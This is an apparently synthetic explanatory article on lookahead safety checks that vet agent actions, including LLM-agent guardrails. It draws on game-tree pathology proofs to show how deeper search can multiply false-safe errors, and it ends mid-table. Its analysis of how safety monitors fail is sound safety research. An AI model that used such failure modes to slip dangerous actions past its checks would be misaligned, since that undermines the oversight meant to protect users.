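# Can deeper lookahead make an agent worse at avoiding catastrophe?

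## What a lookahead safety check does and how it can err

A lookahead safety check vets an agent's action before the agent carries it out. An agent here is any system that chooses one action after another, such as a chess program, a robot, an autopilot, or a language model operating a computer. The check simulates what might follow from the action, estimates how dangerous the resulting states are, and approves or blocks the action accordingly. Its lookahead depth, or horizon, is the number of steps it simulates before making that estimate. A deeper check is often safer, as designers usually expect. But the estimates contain errors, a deeper simulation usually relies on more estimates, and under some conditions the added depth makes the check more likely to approve a dangerous action.

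A small example shows why a safety check looks ahead. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine that starts in a safe state and has two actions, which we can call Stay and Go. Stay leaves the machine where it is. Go moves it to a second state, where nothing bad has happened yet but from which both actions lead to harm. A check that looks one step ahead approves Go because it finds no harm in the second state, and the harm is then unavoidable on the next step. Looking two steps ahead would have caught this, but Miller and colleagues point out that the path from the second state to the harm can be made longer. If the harm comes on the fourth step, a check that searches only for the harm itself approves Go at depths one, two and three, and blocks it at depth four.

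The second state in this example is a trap state, in which the agent can no longer avoid a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such states irrecoverable and give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop in time, even by braking at once. Something similar can happen on a computer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, observed an agent tasked with setting up a Python project. Changing the system's own Python version looks like a harmless upgrade that gets the code running, but it breaks package managers and services that depend on the old version, and fixing this may require reinstalling the system.

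*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses two functions to distinguish a state that is safe now from one that can stay safe. The first, h(s), is zero or less when state s is safe now. The second, V*(s), is the highest value of h that the agent will meet after s if it acts to keep that value as low as possible. A trap state has h(s) ≤ 0 but V*(s) > 0, so it is safe now but the agent cannot avoid becoming unsafe later. A designer can usually specify h, because it is clear what counts as a collision, for example. V* is harder to specify because it depends on everything that can follow, so a lookahead check tries to approximate it.

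### From a proposed action to a verdict

The check first builds a search tree. The root is the current state, and each branch is an action or a response from the environment that leads to a new state, which can branch again. Building the tree requires a way to predict each new state. In chess, the rules determine the next state. In other settings, engineers write a simulator or train a world model, which learns to predict the next state from a state and an action.

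Trees grow too fast for a program to follow every branch to its end, so the simulation stops at the chosen depth. The check then gives each state at that depth an evaluation, which estimates how good or safe the state is without searching further. A backup rule works from these states back to the root, turning their evaluations into a score for the action being considered. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) treats a wide range of strategies as cases of this method, from looking only at the immediate options to searching the whole remaining game.

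The standard backup rule for two-player games is minimax. It takes the maximum where the agent moves, because the agent will pick what is best for itself, and the minimum where the opponent moves. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, give a small tree in which the agent can move to B or C, and the opponent then has two replies to each. The evaluations are −5 and 2 after B, and 3 and 1 after C. The opponent would choose the lower value in each case, so B scores −5, C scores 1, and the agent moves to C. If the evaluation had mistakenly returned 4 instead of −5, B would score 2 and the agent would choose it, which would let the opponent reply with the move that is actually worth −5, the worst outcome in the tree.

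Nau (1979), in *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees*, notes that the second player can also represent the unpredictable responses of the agent's environment. Minimax can then serve as a safety rule that assumes the environment will do the worst it can. Other checks average over possible futures. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, simulate many futures under the agent's current way of acting and estimate the probability of a violation within the horizon. Their check is a shield, which replaces the agent's proposed action with a safer one when the proposed action looks too risky.

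Systems also differ in how they respond to a bad score. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two arrangements for language-model agents. In the first, the model reads the prediction as advice and may disregard it. In the second, the system checks every eligible action before execution, and the result alone determines whether the action runs. A blocked action goes back for revision.

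### Why depth ought to help

The case for deeper lookahead is that a one-step check misses harm four steps away, unless its evaluation happens to recognise the trap. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot that can see two squares in each direction. It can steer around a nearby vat of acid, but it cannot tell that the conveyor belt beside it ends in another vat.

The depth a planner needs depends on the trap. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if the agent will reach harm within k steps whatever it does. A perfect simulation has to cover those k steps plus the step that leads into the trap. In the four-step version of Stay and Go, k is 3, so the required depth is 4. For the car, the time it takes to brake to a standstill sets an upper limit on how far ahead the agent must plan. Thomas and colleagues assume that some such limit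 exists for every trap in the environment. Under that assumption, a planner with perfect foresight and enough depth can avoid the traps as well as the harm itself.

Games gave a second reason to trust deeper search. It gets closer to the end of the game, where there is less left to guess, and finds events that a shallower search would miss. Chess seemed to confirm this. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) lists the deeper minimax trees that faster hardware allowed among the key reasons for the success of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

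This argument relies heavily on perfect foresight, though. Any finite search can miss an event just past the point where it stops, which chess programmers call the horizon effect, and its evaluations at that point are guesses. When the simulation runs on a learned model, each imperfect prediction becomes the input to the next, so, as Thomas and colleagues warn, accuracy gets worse as the horizon grows. A deeper check can therefore detect more real harm, but it also has more opportunities for error. Which effect is larger must be determined by experiment, or by mathematical analysis where the tree is regular enough.

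### Two errors with unequal costs

A check makes a false-safe error when it classifies a trap state or a dangerous action as safe, and it raises a false alarm when it classifies a safe state or action as dangerous. In the Stay and Go example, approving Go is a false-safe error and blocking Stay would be a false alarm.

The search produces the two kinds of error in different ways. A state is a trap only if every course of action open to the agent ends badly. But the check will call a state safe if it finds just one course that looks all right, and a single overoptimistic evaluation can make a bad course look that way. The proofs that deeper search can multiply errors start from this difference.

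The two errors also do unequal harm. After a false alarm, the agent loses some time or reward but can usually try something else, whereas a false-safe error about a catastrophe may leave no second try. Suppose a needless block loses 1 unit of reward and a catastrophe loses 1,000. If an action has probability p of leading to catastrophe, the average loss is 1,000p from approving it and 1 − p from blocking it, so approval makes sense only when p is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. A check for rare disasters therefore has to distinguish 0.05 percent from 0.5 percent, which is much harder with a noisy estimate than distinguishing 40 percent from 60 percent.

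Thomas and colleagues build the inequality into the agent's training. An unsafe state, once entered, pays −C at every step from then on, and they calculate how large C must be for every safe action to score higher than every unsafe one:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step, γ is the agent's discount factor per step, and H is the longest possible delay between entering a trap and the harm. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if harm follows within 10 steps, and about 1.73 if it can take 100. A longer delay requires a larger penalty because the agent can collect more reward before the harm and discounts the harm more.

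False alarms still matter. A check that blocked everything would never make a false-safe error, but nobody would use it. Miller and colleagues change their example so that choosing Go a second time returns the machine to its starting state, while choosing Stay at that point leads to harm. A machine that always chooses Go is safe. But a common cautious rule allows only states from which the machine can stay safe forever by choosing Stay, so it blocks Go at every step. If each Go gives a reward of 1 and γ is again 0.99, the machine gets a total discounted reward of 0 under this rule, when a better rule would let it get 100.

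Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a safety check when dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous, a check that approves all 1,000 is right 99 percent of the time and misses every danger. Zhao and colleagues point out that, in predictions for language-model agents, a predictor can miss a substantial share of the risky records and still have high accuracy because it labels the far more numerous safe ones correctly. Finding out whether depth has made a check more dangerous therefore requires its false-safe rate as a separate figure, alongside its false-alarm rate.

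### Ranking actions and comparing them with a limit

Once the scores have reached the root, a safety check commonly uses them in one of two ways. A ranking check picks the available action with the best score. A threshold check compares each score with a fixed limit. Chen and colleagues use a threshold check. Their agent may choose only among candidate actions whose predicted risk is at most a preset value. If none qualifies, the agent receives guidance and proposes new ones. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield also uses a threshold, which limits the estimated probability of a violation.

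The same scoring error can be harmless in one kind of check and disastrous in the other. In the example below, the true danger scores are 20 for Stay and 60 for Go, and the threshold check approves any action that scores 50 or less. The first row shows the true scores, and the other rows contain different kinds of error.

| Score for Stay | Score for Go | Ranking check | Threshold check |
|---|---|---|---|
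| 20 | 60 | chooses Stay | approves Stay, blocks Go |
| 5 | 45 | chooses Stay | approves both (false-safe error on Go) |
| 55 | 95 | chooses Stay | blocks both (false alarm on Stay) |
| 58 | 53 | chooses Go (false-safe error) | blocks both (false alarm on Stay) |

In the second and third rows, the search has shifted both scores by the same amount. Their order is unchanged, so the ranking check still picks the right action, but the threshold check wrongly blocks an action in one row and wrongly allows one in the other. In the last row, the order has flipped, so the ranking check picks Go, while the threshold check blocks it. A ranking check also always picks something, a weakness the table doesn't show. If every available action leads into a trap, it returns the one that looks least bad, whereas a threshold check with accurate scores would block them all, and the agent would need a different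 plan.

Research on search depth distinguishes evaluation accuracy, which is how close the backed-up score comes to the true value, from decision accuracy, which is how often the search picks a correct action. For a game without draws, *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) defines a correct decision as a move to a position from which the player can force a win. Decision accuracy is therefore only of interest where the moves differ in this respect, since a player whose every move loses has no correct decision to make.

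Less accurate scores do not always lead to different choices. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, describe a bias in backed-up scores that resembles adding a constant to all of them, which lowers evaluation accuracy without changing the choice of move. Small errors can still change the ranking when scores are close. If two actions have true scores of 49 and 51, errors of only 2 points each can reverse their order. Most of the work on games measures how well a program chooses among moves, which depends on ranking. Its favorable results do not automatically apply to a safety check with a fixed limit, because a constant shift in the scores can let a dangerous action through.

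### The discovery that depth can hurt

Until the end of the 1970s, people believed in deeper search because of their experience with game programs. Nau's 1979 dissertation at Duke University began when B. Chandrasekaran suggested that he find out when searching n + 1 levels is better than searching n. Nau knew of no earlier theoretical work on the question. A deeper search gives more information, he wrote, but the evaluations are estimates, and in some trees their errors obscure the real information. He proved that in infinitely many game trees, searching deeper without reaching the end of the game makes the choice of move more and more random.

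Don Beal independently reached a related conclusion in 1980. He wanted to show why scores backed up by minimax are more trustworthy than the evaluations they come from, but in his simple model they were slightly less so. He called the result "disappointing" in a passage that Sadikov and colleagues quote. Beal's finding concerned the accuracy of evaluations, while Nau's concerned the accuracy of decisions. Nau called the behaviour of his trees pathological, and later papers, including *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010), use the term "lookahead pathology" for cases in which searching deeper makes decisions worse.

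## Proofs that deeper search can multiply evaluation errors

Beal and Nau both worked with games that have no draws, so every position is a forced win for one of the two players. An evaluation can mistake a lost position for a won one (a false win) or a won position for a lost one (a false loss). When the player is an agent and losing means catastrophe, a false win is a false-safe error and a false loss is a false alarm. In their proofs, Beal and Nau start with the rates of both errors at the edge of the search and work out the rates at each level up the tree.

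### Error rates from one level to the next

Luštrek, in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, gives the equations for a win/loss model of the kind Beal used. Every position has b moves, the evaluations at the edge of the search are independent of each other, and "won" or "lost" always refers to the player whose turn it is. A position is then lost only if all b moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. Let k be the share of lost positions at one level, p the chance that a lost position there looks won, and q the chance that a won position looks lost. A prime marks the same quantity one level closer to the root:

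k′ = (1 − k)^b

p′ = 1 − (1 − q)^b

The problem comes from the second equation. A lost position looks lost only if the search recognises all b of the opponent's winning positions. If it mistakes even one of them for a loss, the player seems to have a winning move.

The opposite mistake is harder to make. For a won position to look lost, the search has to misjudge every winning move while judging all the other moves correctly. With two moves per position, the chance is

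q′ = [2k(1 − k)p(1 − q) + k²p²] / (1 − k′)

where the first term covers positions with one winning move and the second covers positions with two.

Each level of search thus turns false losses into false wins and false wins into false losses. Suppose each position has two moves, both error rates start at 5 percent, and k is 0.382, the value at which the share of lost positions stays the same from level to level. One level up, the rates are 9.8 percent for false wins and 3.7 percent for false losses. Four levels up, the rates are 10.2 and 10.8 percent.

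These rates determine how often the player picks the wrong move. Suppose one of two moves wins and the other loses. The player picks the losing move if the search misjudges both. If it misjudges only one, the two moves look alike and the player has to guess. The overall error rate is therefore ½(p + q), where p is the rate of misjudging the winning move, which leaves the opponent in a lost position, and q is the rate of misjudging the losing move, which leaves the opponent in a won one. In the example, the player is wrong 5 percent of the time when it evaluates the two resulting positions directly. With one to four levels of search beneath them, it is wrong 6.7, 7.3, 9.7 and 10.5 percent of the time. Luštrek notes that the error approaches 50 percent as the depth increases, which is no better than chance.

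Nau proved that deeper search can make the choice of move increasingly random. His proof covers evaluations that can take any whole-number value from 0 to some maximum r. In his trees, every position where the choice matters has m correct moves and n incorrect ones. The evaluation's errors are independent, and it underrates won positions in the same way as it overrates lost ones. As the search gets deeper, the chance of a correct decision approaches m/(m + n), the same as choosing at random, for almost every pattern of errors and all but finitely many values of m and n. This happens because the moves become more and more likely to receive the same backed-up score, so the player has to guess among them.

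### Positions with no good move

Zuckerman and colleagues looked at a single step of this process. Their evaluation is wrong with probability e, the agent has two moves, and the search goes one move deeper instead of evaluating the current position directly. What happens to the error depends on which moves are actually good:

| The agent's two moves | Error after one more level | If e is 10% | Kind of error in a safety check |
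|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | e² | 1% | False alarm |
| One safe, one dangerous | e(1 − e) | 9% | False alarm |
| Both dangerous | 1 − (1 − e)² | 19% | False-safe error |

If both moves are safe, the position looks dangerous only if the search evaluates both incorrectly. If only one is safe, the position looks dangerous only if the search evaluates that move incorrectly and the dangerous one correctly. In both cases the extra level reduces the error. If both moves are dangerous, a single mistake makes the position look safe, and the error almost doubles. Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that the error can grow only in positions where both moves are dangerous.

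In a safety check, such positions are trap states, so the false-safe error is the one that grows. When only the agent moves, every state that follows a trap state is also a trap state. The last row of the table therefore applies at each level of search until the search reaches the harm.

The environment's turn has the opposite effect if the check assumes the worst response. A position with only safe responses looks dangerous if the search misjudges even one of them, so false alarms become more common. The search misses a real danger only if it misjudges every harmful response.

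Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every interesting game contains positions in which all moves lose, because otherwise the player to move could always win. But a deeper search does not necessarily do worse at such a position. Suppose each of the agent's two losing moves gives the opponent two winning replies. If e is 10 percent, the search misses both replies to a given move 1 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the agent's moves looks safe is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent, compared with the original 10 percent.

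### A doomed action and a safe one

The following worked example, which is this reference's own, applies the same arithmetic to an agent choosing between two actions. One action is doomed, because it leads to harm whatever the agent does next, but the harm lies beyond the depth the search reaches. The other is safe, and so is everything that can follow it.

The agent has b options at each later step, so a search d steps beyond an action reaches n = b^d states. The evaluation labels each of these states safe or dangerous, and each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Because the agent controls every step, the backup rule takes the maximum. An action therefore looks safe if the evaluation labels at least one of the n states safe.

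The doomed action looks dangerous only if the evaluation gets all n states right, so it looks safe with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. The safe action looks dangerous only if the evaluation gets all n states wrong, which has probability e^n. A ranking check that breaks ties at random then chooses the doomed action with probability

½[1 − (1 − e)^n + e^n]

A threshold check approves the doomed action whenever it looks safe. With e at 5 percent and two options per step, the two checks perform as follows:

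| Depth beyond the action | States evaluated per action | Ranking check chooses the doomed action | Threshold check approves the doomed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 9.3% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8% | 33.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 28.0% | 56.0% |
| 5 | 32 | 40.3% | 80.6% |

The first extra step makes no difference to the ranking check, because the doomed action looks safe more often but the safe action looks dangerous less often. After that, the safe action almost never looks dangerous, so nothing offsets the rise in false-safe errors. The ranking check approaches a coin toss between two actions that both look safe, and the doomed action passes the threshold check nearly every time.

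Suppose the harm comes at the sixth step and the evaluation always recognises actual harm. At depth 6, it labels all 64 states after the doomed action dangerous. The agent can then choose that action only if the evaluation also mislabels all 64 states after the safe action as dangerous, which has practically no chance of happening. The check therefore goes from its worst at depth 5 to almost perfect at depth 6.

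A better evaluation could prevent the rise, but to keep the ranking check's error at 5 percent at depth 5, e would have to be about 0.33 percent, a fifteenth of its original value. Roughly, the evaluation's error has to halve each time the number of states doubles. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, reports a similar result by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For one class of games and a wide range of evaluations, Pearl showed that the error must fall by more than half at each successive depth to avoid pathology.

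The example depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the evaluation instead made one judgment about each action and repeated it for every state that follows, both checks would let the doomed action through 5 percent of the time at every depth short of the harm. If the 32 states at depth 5 fell into four groups of eight, with one shared error per group, the ranking check would choose the doomed action 9.3 percent of the time instead of 40.3 percent. The risk therefore depends on the number of independent chances to be wrong, which can be much smaller than the number of states. Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledge that errors are often shared in this way, since an evaluation that is wrong about one position is likely to be wrong about the positions that follow it.

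A designer could also change the backup rule so that the check treats an action as dangerous if any continuation looks dangerous. At depth 5, a threshold check with this rule would almost never approve the doomed action, but it would block the safe one 80.6 percent of the time. A ranking check would do no better than before, choosing the doomed action 40.3 percent of the time, because both actions would usually look dangerous and it would have to choose at random. The pessimistic rule therefore helps only if the agent can refuse both actions. Most safe actions also have some dangerous continuations, if only because the agent could later do something foolish, so the rule would block them even if every evaluation were correct.

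### When an opponent or the environment moves in between

The doomed action does so well in the example partly because the agent moves at every step. *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search* (Lim and Lee, 2006) restates Pearl's equations for games in which the players alternate. When the sides are evenly matched, both kinds of error grow with the height of the tree. When one side wins almost everywhere, minimax can filter errors out. In a tree with two moves per position where the player to move is almost always lost, the rate of false wins falls toward zero if it starts below 61.8 percent and rises toward 100 percent if it starts above that.

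In the doomed-action example, suppose the agent has two possible moves, the environment has two possible responses to each, and the check assumes the worst response. If every response is harmful, a 5 percent false-safe rate falls to about 0.5 percent over one round of moves, because the evaluation has to misjudge both responses to the same move. If only one response to each move is harmful, the rate rises to about 9.3 percent. If the agent moved at both steps, it would rise to 18.5 percent. Worst-case search therefore protects well against harm that almost any response would cause, but much less against harm that depends on one particular response.

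Lim and Lee also show that over two levels of alternating moves, either kind of error can increase at most b-fold if the other kind is absent at the edge of the search. In evenly matched games with two moves per position, one of the error rates can increase at most about 1.54-fold.

Lim and Lee mainly studied forward pruning, in which a program skips branches that seem unlikely to matter. They proved that skipping some of the agent's own moves can only lower an action's score, whereas skipping some of the opponent's replies can only raise it. In a safety check, leaving out some of the environment's possible responses can therefore make a dangerous action look safe, but leaving out some of the agent's own options can only cause false alarms. They tested the effect on a million random trees per setting, with five moves per position. The program still chose the fourth- or fifth-best move fairly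 often when they removed three randomly chosen replies at each of the opponent's turns, but rarely when they removed three of the player's own moves instead.

A deeper tree gives the program more chances to wrongly skip a branch. Lim and Lee found that if the chance of this error is the same at every depth, the number of errors grows faster than minimax can filter them out. To keep the error at the root constant, the program has to skip exponentially less as it goes deeper.

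### Pearl's game

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, looked for the effect in a game with definite rules and a natural evaluation. Pearl had invented the game to study the efficiency of search programs, not to make deep search fail. Each square of a grid is randomly assigned a 1 or a 0. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The second player does the same horizontally, and they keep taking turns until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. Otherwise, the other player wins.

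Nau gave each square a 38.2 percent chance of containing a 1. On large boards, a higher or lower chance would make one player almost certain to have a forced win from the start. The evaluation counts the 1s on the remaining board, because the last player is more likely to win when there are more of them.

Nau then calculated the exact chance of a correct move when one half of the board is a forced win and the other a forced loss, so that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The results for positions seven, ten and fourteen moves from the end are:

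| Search depth | 7 moves from the end | 10 moves from the end | 14 moves from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 67.5% | 60.1% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 66.6% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.3% | 66.3% | 58.6% |
| 4 | 79.0% | 65.8% | 58.0% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 65.8% | 57.5% |
| 6 | 100% | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| 7 | 100% | 65.6% | 56.7% |
| 8 | – | 58.1% | 56.2% |
| 9 | – | 100% | 55.6% |
| 10 | – | 100% | 54.2% |
| 11 | – | – | 55.2% |
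| 12 | – | – | 50.1% |
| 13 | – | – | 100% |
| 14 | – | – | 100% |

When the search starts seven moves from the end, each increase in depth improves accuracy. When it starts ten moves from the end, accuracy falls from 67.5 percent at depth 1 to 58.1 percent at depth 8, with a small recovery at depth 7, and then jumps to 100 percent at depth 9. The jump occurs because a depth-9 search reaches positions one move from the end, where only two squares remain. The player with the last move wins if either square is a 1, so the count identifies every win and loss correctly. When the search starts fourteen moves from the end, a depth-12 search is almost exactly as accurate as guessing.

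In the ten-move and fourteen-move columns, the search does worst at the last depth before it becomes perfect, as in the example with the doomed action. This may be partly because a board with two moves left has only four squares. Its count must be a whole number from 0 to 4, so the two halves are likely to tie often.

The evaluation becomes more accurate near the end of the game. Nau measured how often a player who directly compared the counts of the two halves would choose correctly. The rate rose from 58.8 percent with fifteen moves left to 94.7 percent with three left. A deeper search therefore uses much better evaluations, but also many more of them. With ten moves left, a search to depth 8 combines the counts of 256 small boards.

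Nau also checked the calculation by simulating 3,200 games for each distance from the end, and the results agreed to within 4 percent. He could not extend the exact calculation beyond fifteen moves. An attempt at sixteen ran for about 48 hours before the computer crashed.

A different backup rule removed the decline. Pearl had suggested treating each evaluation as a probability of winning and combining them as if they were independent, instead of taking maxima and minima. Nau tested this rule on the same game. Ten moves from the end, its accuracy rose from 67.0 percent at depth 1 to 74.7 percent at depth 8, compared with 58.1 percent for minimax at depth 8. The deeper boards therefore contained useful information, but minimax lost it by treating rough estimates as exact.

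However, the player making better decisions won only slightly more often. In 3,200 ten-move games, with both players searching to depth 8, the player using probabilities beat the player using minimax 53.8 percent of the time. Nau's explanation is that a game depends on a series of decisions, and a player who makes a mistake can recover if the opponent makes one later. An agent cannot recover from a trap state, so the accuracy of individual decisions matters more for a safety check than it did in these games.

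### The effect of more options

Nau's 1983 paper also contains a more general theorem, which allows errors to depend on each other to some extent. Let c be the smallest chance, anywhere in the tree, that the evaluation returns its highest possible value. Evaluations of other positions at the same depth may reduce this chance, but by no more than a factor ρ. If c/ρ is greater than a threshold w(b), the probability that all the available moves receive the same backed-up score approaches 1 as the search gets deeper. The threshold is the solution between 0 and 1 of

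x = [1 − (1 − x)^b]^b

and it falls as the number of moves b increases. It is 0.382 for two moves, 0.165 for ten and 0.056 for fifty. An evaluation that sometimes gives its top score by mistake may therefore work well when the agent has two options and fail when it has fifty.

With ten moves per position and c/ρ at 0.2, the theorem implies a greater than 99.99 percent chance that all moves get the same score from depth 6 onward. That shared score is the best possible one for whichever side moves last in the search. If a safety search ends on the agent's move, every action therefore looks perfectly safe and passes a threshold check, whereas if it ends on the environment's move, every action looks as dangerous as possible. Adding a single step to the search could turn false-safe errors into false alarms, or the reverse.

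Nau tested the effect of having more moves to choose from, using versions of Pearl's game in which players divide the board into more than two parts. Seven moves from the end, with two parts, accuracy rose from 76.2 percent at depth 1 to 81.1 percent at depth 5. Over the same depths, it fell from 66.6 to 62.4 percent with three parts, from 61.3 to 56.9 percent with four, and from 59.4 to 53.8 percent with five. The game does not meet all the theorem's conditions, because the evaluation can never give its top score to a lost board. Those conditions are therefore sufficient for pathology but not necessary.

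### What the proofs take for granted

In *Minimaxing Theory and Practice*, Kaindl doubted that these results reveal much about real games. Nau's original proof assumes that every position has the same number of moves, that right and wrong moves occur in the same proportion wherever the choice matters, and that the evaluation's errors are independent. Kaindl objected particularly to the assumption of independent errors. The positions in a chess search all descend from the same board, and each move changes only a few relationships between the pieces, so both their true values and the evaluation's errors are connected. Drawing on work by Beal, Nau and others, Kaindl concluded that minimax pathology requires either true values or errors to be independent. Nau's own results support this, since he found no pathology in a version of Pearl's game where related positions have similar values. *A min-max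 random game on a graph that is not a tree*, a 2024 mathematics paper, also reports general agreement that dependence may remove the pathology.

Kaindl also discusses Schrüfer's version of the model, which gives overestimates and underestimates separate error rates. Schrüfer found that deeper search could avoid pathology when the rates were low. But underestimates had to be almost absent, and Kaindl did not think this condition satisfactorily matched experience with chess programs.

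Another assumption is that every line of play has the same length, as in Pearl's game, so a search learns nothing for certain until it has almost reached the end. Pearl showed that pathology disappears if some lines end early, at random points throughout the tree. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested this with a game-playing program and two evaluations. Deeper search made the program worse when the evaluation recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels. A safety check is in a similar position if some paths from a trap state lead to visible harm sooner than others, although the evaluation can still wrongly rate the trap state as safe if the harm stays hidden on even one path.

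In a passage that Kaindl quotes, Pearl called error amplification "an established fact" and suggested that other processes merely hide it in games such as chess. If so, a program could play better with deeper search and still lose part of the benefit to multiplied errors.

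## Models in which deeper search reduces error

Something in chess must strongly offset the multiplication of errors. Kaindl describes a tournament that Ken Thompson held between versions of the program Belle, which used the same evaluation but searched from three to eight half-moves ahead. Each extra half-move added about 250 points to a version's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength. A player with that lead should score about 81 percent against the weaker side. The version that searched eight half-moves ahead beat the one that searched seven by 16½ to 3½. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and not all of them apply to a safety check.

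### Neighbouring positions with similar values

In Pearl's game, the squares are independent, so a board can have one excellent half and one hopeless half. In chess, a move changes so little that a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. Chess therefore has higher local similarity, the degree to which states close together in the search tree have similar true values.

Nau built local similarity into what he called incremental games, which use the same board, moves and evaluation as Pearl's game but fill the squares differently. Every branch of the game tree gets a random +1 or −1. A square gets a 1 if the numbers along the path to it have a positive sum, and a 0 otherwise. Two squares whose paths separate only at the last move share all but the last of these numbers, so they usually match.

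Nau simulated 3,200 games of each length from three to fourteen moves and found no pathology at any length. The share of correct choices rose with depth:

| Search depth | 10 moves from the end | 14 moves from the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.2% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 89.8% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 96.2% | 94.6% |
| 8 | 98.4% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 97.3% |
| 12 | – | 98.1% |

Ten moves from the end, the rate of wrong choices fell from 11.8 percent at depth 1 to 1.6 percent at depth 8, whereas in Pearl's game it rose from 32.5 to 41.9 percent. In these simulations, Nau generated the winning and losing boards separately. When Nau repeated them in 1983 with pairs of boards from the same game, accuracy rose from 92.0 to 98.8 percent over the same depths. Deeper search also improved accuracy when there were more moves to choose from. With five, accuracy seven moves from the end rose from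 96.9 percent at depth 1 to 99.8 percent at depth 5.

The new way of filling the board also makes the evaluation more accurate, which confounds the comparison. Before any deeper search, counting the 1s picks the correct half 88 percent of the time in an incremental game but only 67 percent in Pearl's game. Kaindl pointed out this difference, and he also thought the gains in incremental games were too small to explain the dramatic gains in chess.

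### Graded values

Deeper search can also help when neighbouring positions are unrelated. *Why Minimax Works* (Luštrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) removed the pathology by changing how Beal's model represents values and errors. In Beal's model, a position is either won or lost, and the evaluation is wrong equally often at every depth. In the new model, a position's true value is a real number, and the evaluation adds a random error whose typical size is the same at every depth.

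To compare the two models, one can treat every value above some cutoff as a win and every value below it as a loss. The evaluation is then less likely to mistake a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, when the position's true value is farther from the cutoff. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the evaluation puts a position on the wrong side 16 percent of the time when its true value is 1 away from the cutoff, 2.3 percent when it is 2 away, and 0.1 percent when it is 3 away.

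Deeper positions tend to be further from the cutoff. Luštrek explains in *Pathology in heuristic search* that a single move changes a position's value by a limited amount, so the positions just after an undecided one are also close to undecided. Many moves later, one side may be clearly winning. A deeper search therefore evaluates positions that are easier to judge, which reduces mistakes enough to offset the multiplication of errors that Beal found.

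This argument applies to a safety check only if danger becomes easier to recognise as the harm approaches. It does when a car is sliding toward a wall, but it may not when the agent changes the system's Python version, because everything could look normal until a service fails.

The pathology returns when the evaluation has too few distinct values, a property called granularity. Luštrek's doctoral thesis *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih* (2007) traces this to the backup rule. Taking maxima removes low values from the tree and taking minima removes high ones, so the range shrinks at each level. If the evaluation starts with only a few values, soon only two are left, and the model behaves like Beal's.

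This happens faster when each position has more moves. Suppose an evaluation grades positions from 1 to 5, with all grades equally likely and independent. After one level of maxima and one of minima, the share of scores that are 4 or 5 is 41 percent with two moves per position and 94 percent with ten. The process is slower when nearby moves have similar values, because the backup rule then has less to discard.

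Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, report a later result by Luštrek, Gams and Bratko on how many values are enough for deeper search to reduce error. If the values of neighbouring positions are independent, the required number grows exponentially with the number of moves. If they cluster around the value of the preceding position, a fairly small number is enough. Most chess programs use thousands of values, which may be one reason deeper search works for them. A safety check that labels states "safe" or "dangerous", or grades them from 1 to 5, uses far fewer.

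Earlier researchers disagreed about whether it helps to increase granularity, the number of different values an evaluation can return. Zuckerman and colleagues report that Bratko and Gams, as well as Pearl, concluded that adding values does not prevent pathology, whereas Scheucher and Kaindl found that it sharply reduced the errors of deeper search. The real-valued model suggests that extra values help when they make the evaluation less likely to misjudge clear cases. Splitting "safe" into a hundred grades would achieve little if the evaluation still mistook the worst states for the best ones 5 percent of the time.

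### Endings that come early

Pearl doubted that local similarity explained the success of chess programs. As Sadikov and colleagues report, he argued that few chess positions are so strong that one bad move cannot spoil them, so neighbouring positions are not similar enough. He thought the programs succeeded because real games have many early endings. A position just before checkmate is easy to judge, and a deeper search finds more such positions, so it replaces guesses with reliable evaluations.

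Pearl showed that endings scattered through the tree can remove the pathology. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports that this happens when every position's chance of being an ending exceeds a certain threshold. The paper also proves that an evaluation that does not check for certain patterns of forced wins becomes less likely to force a win as the search deepens.

The following calculation, which is not from these papers, extends the earlier example of the doomed action to show how common the endings might have to be in a safety check. The agent has two options at each step, and the evaluation mislabels 5 percent of the states where harm has not yet happened. Suppose each later state also has some chance of containing visible harm, which the evaluation always recognises and which ends that branch. The table gives the chance that the doomed action looks safe.

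| Depth beyond the action | No early harm | 25% chance of harm at each state | 60% chance of harm at each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
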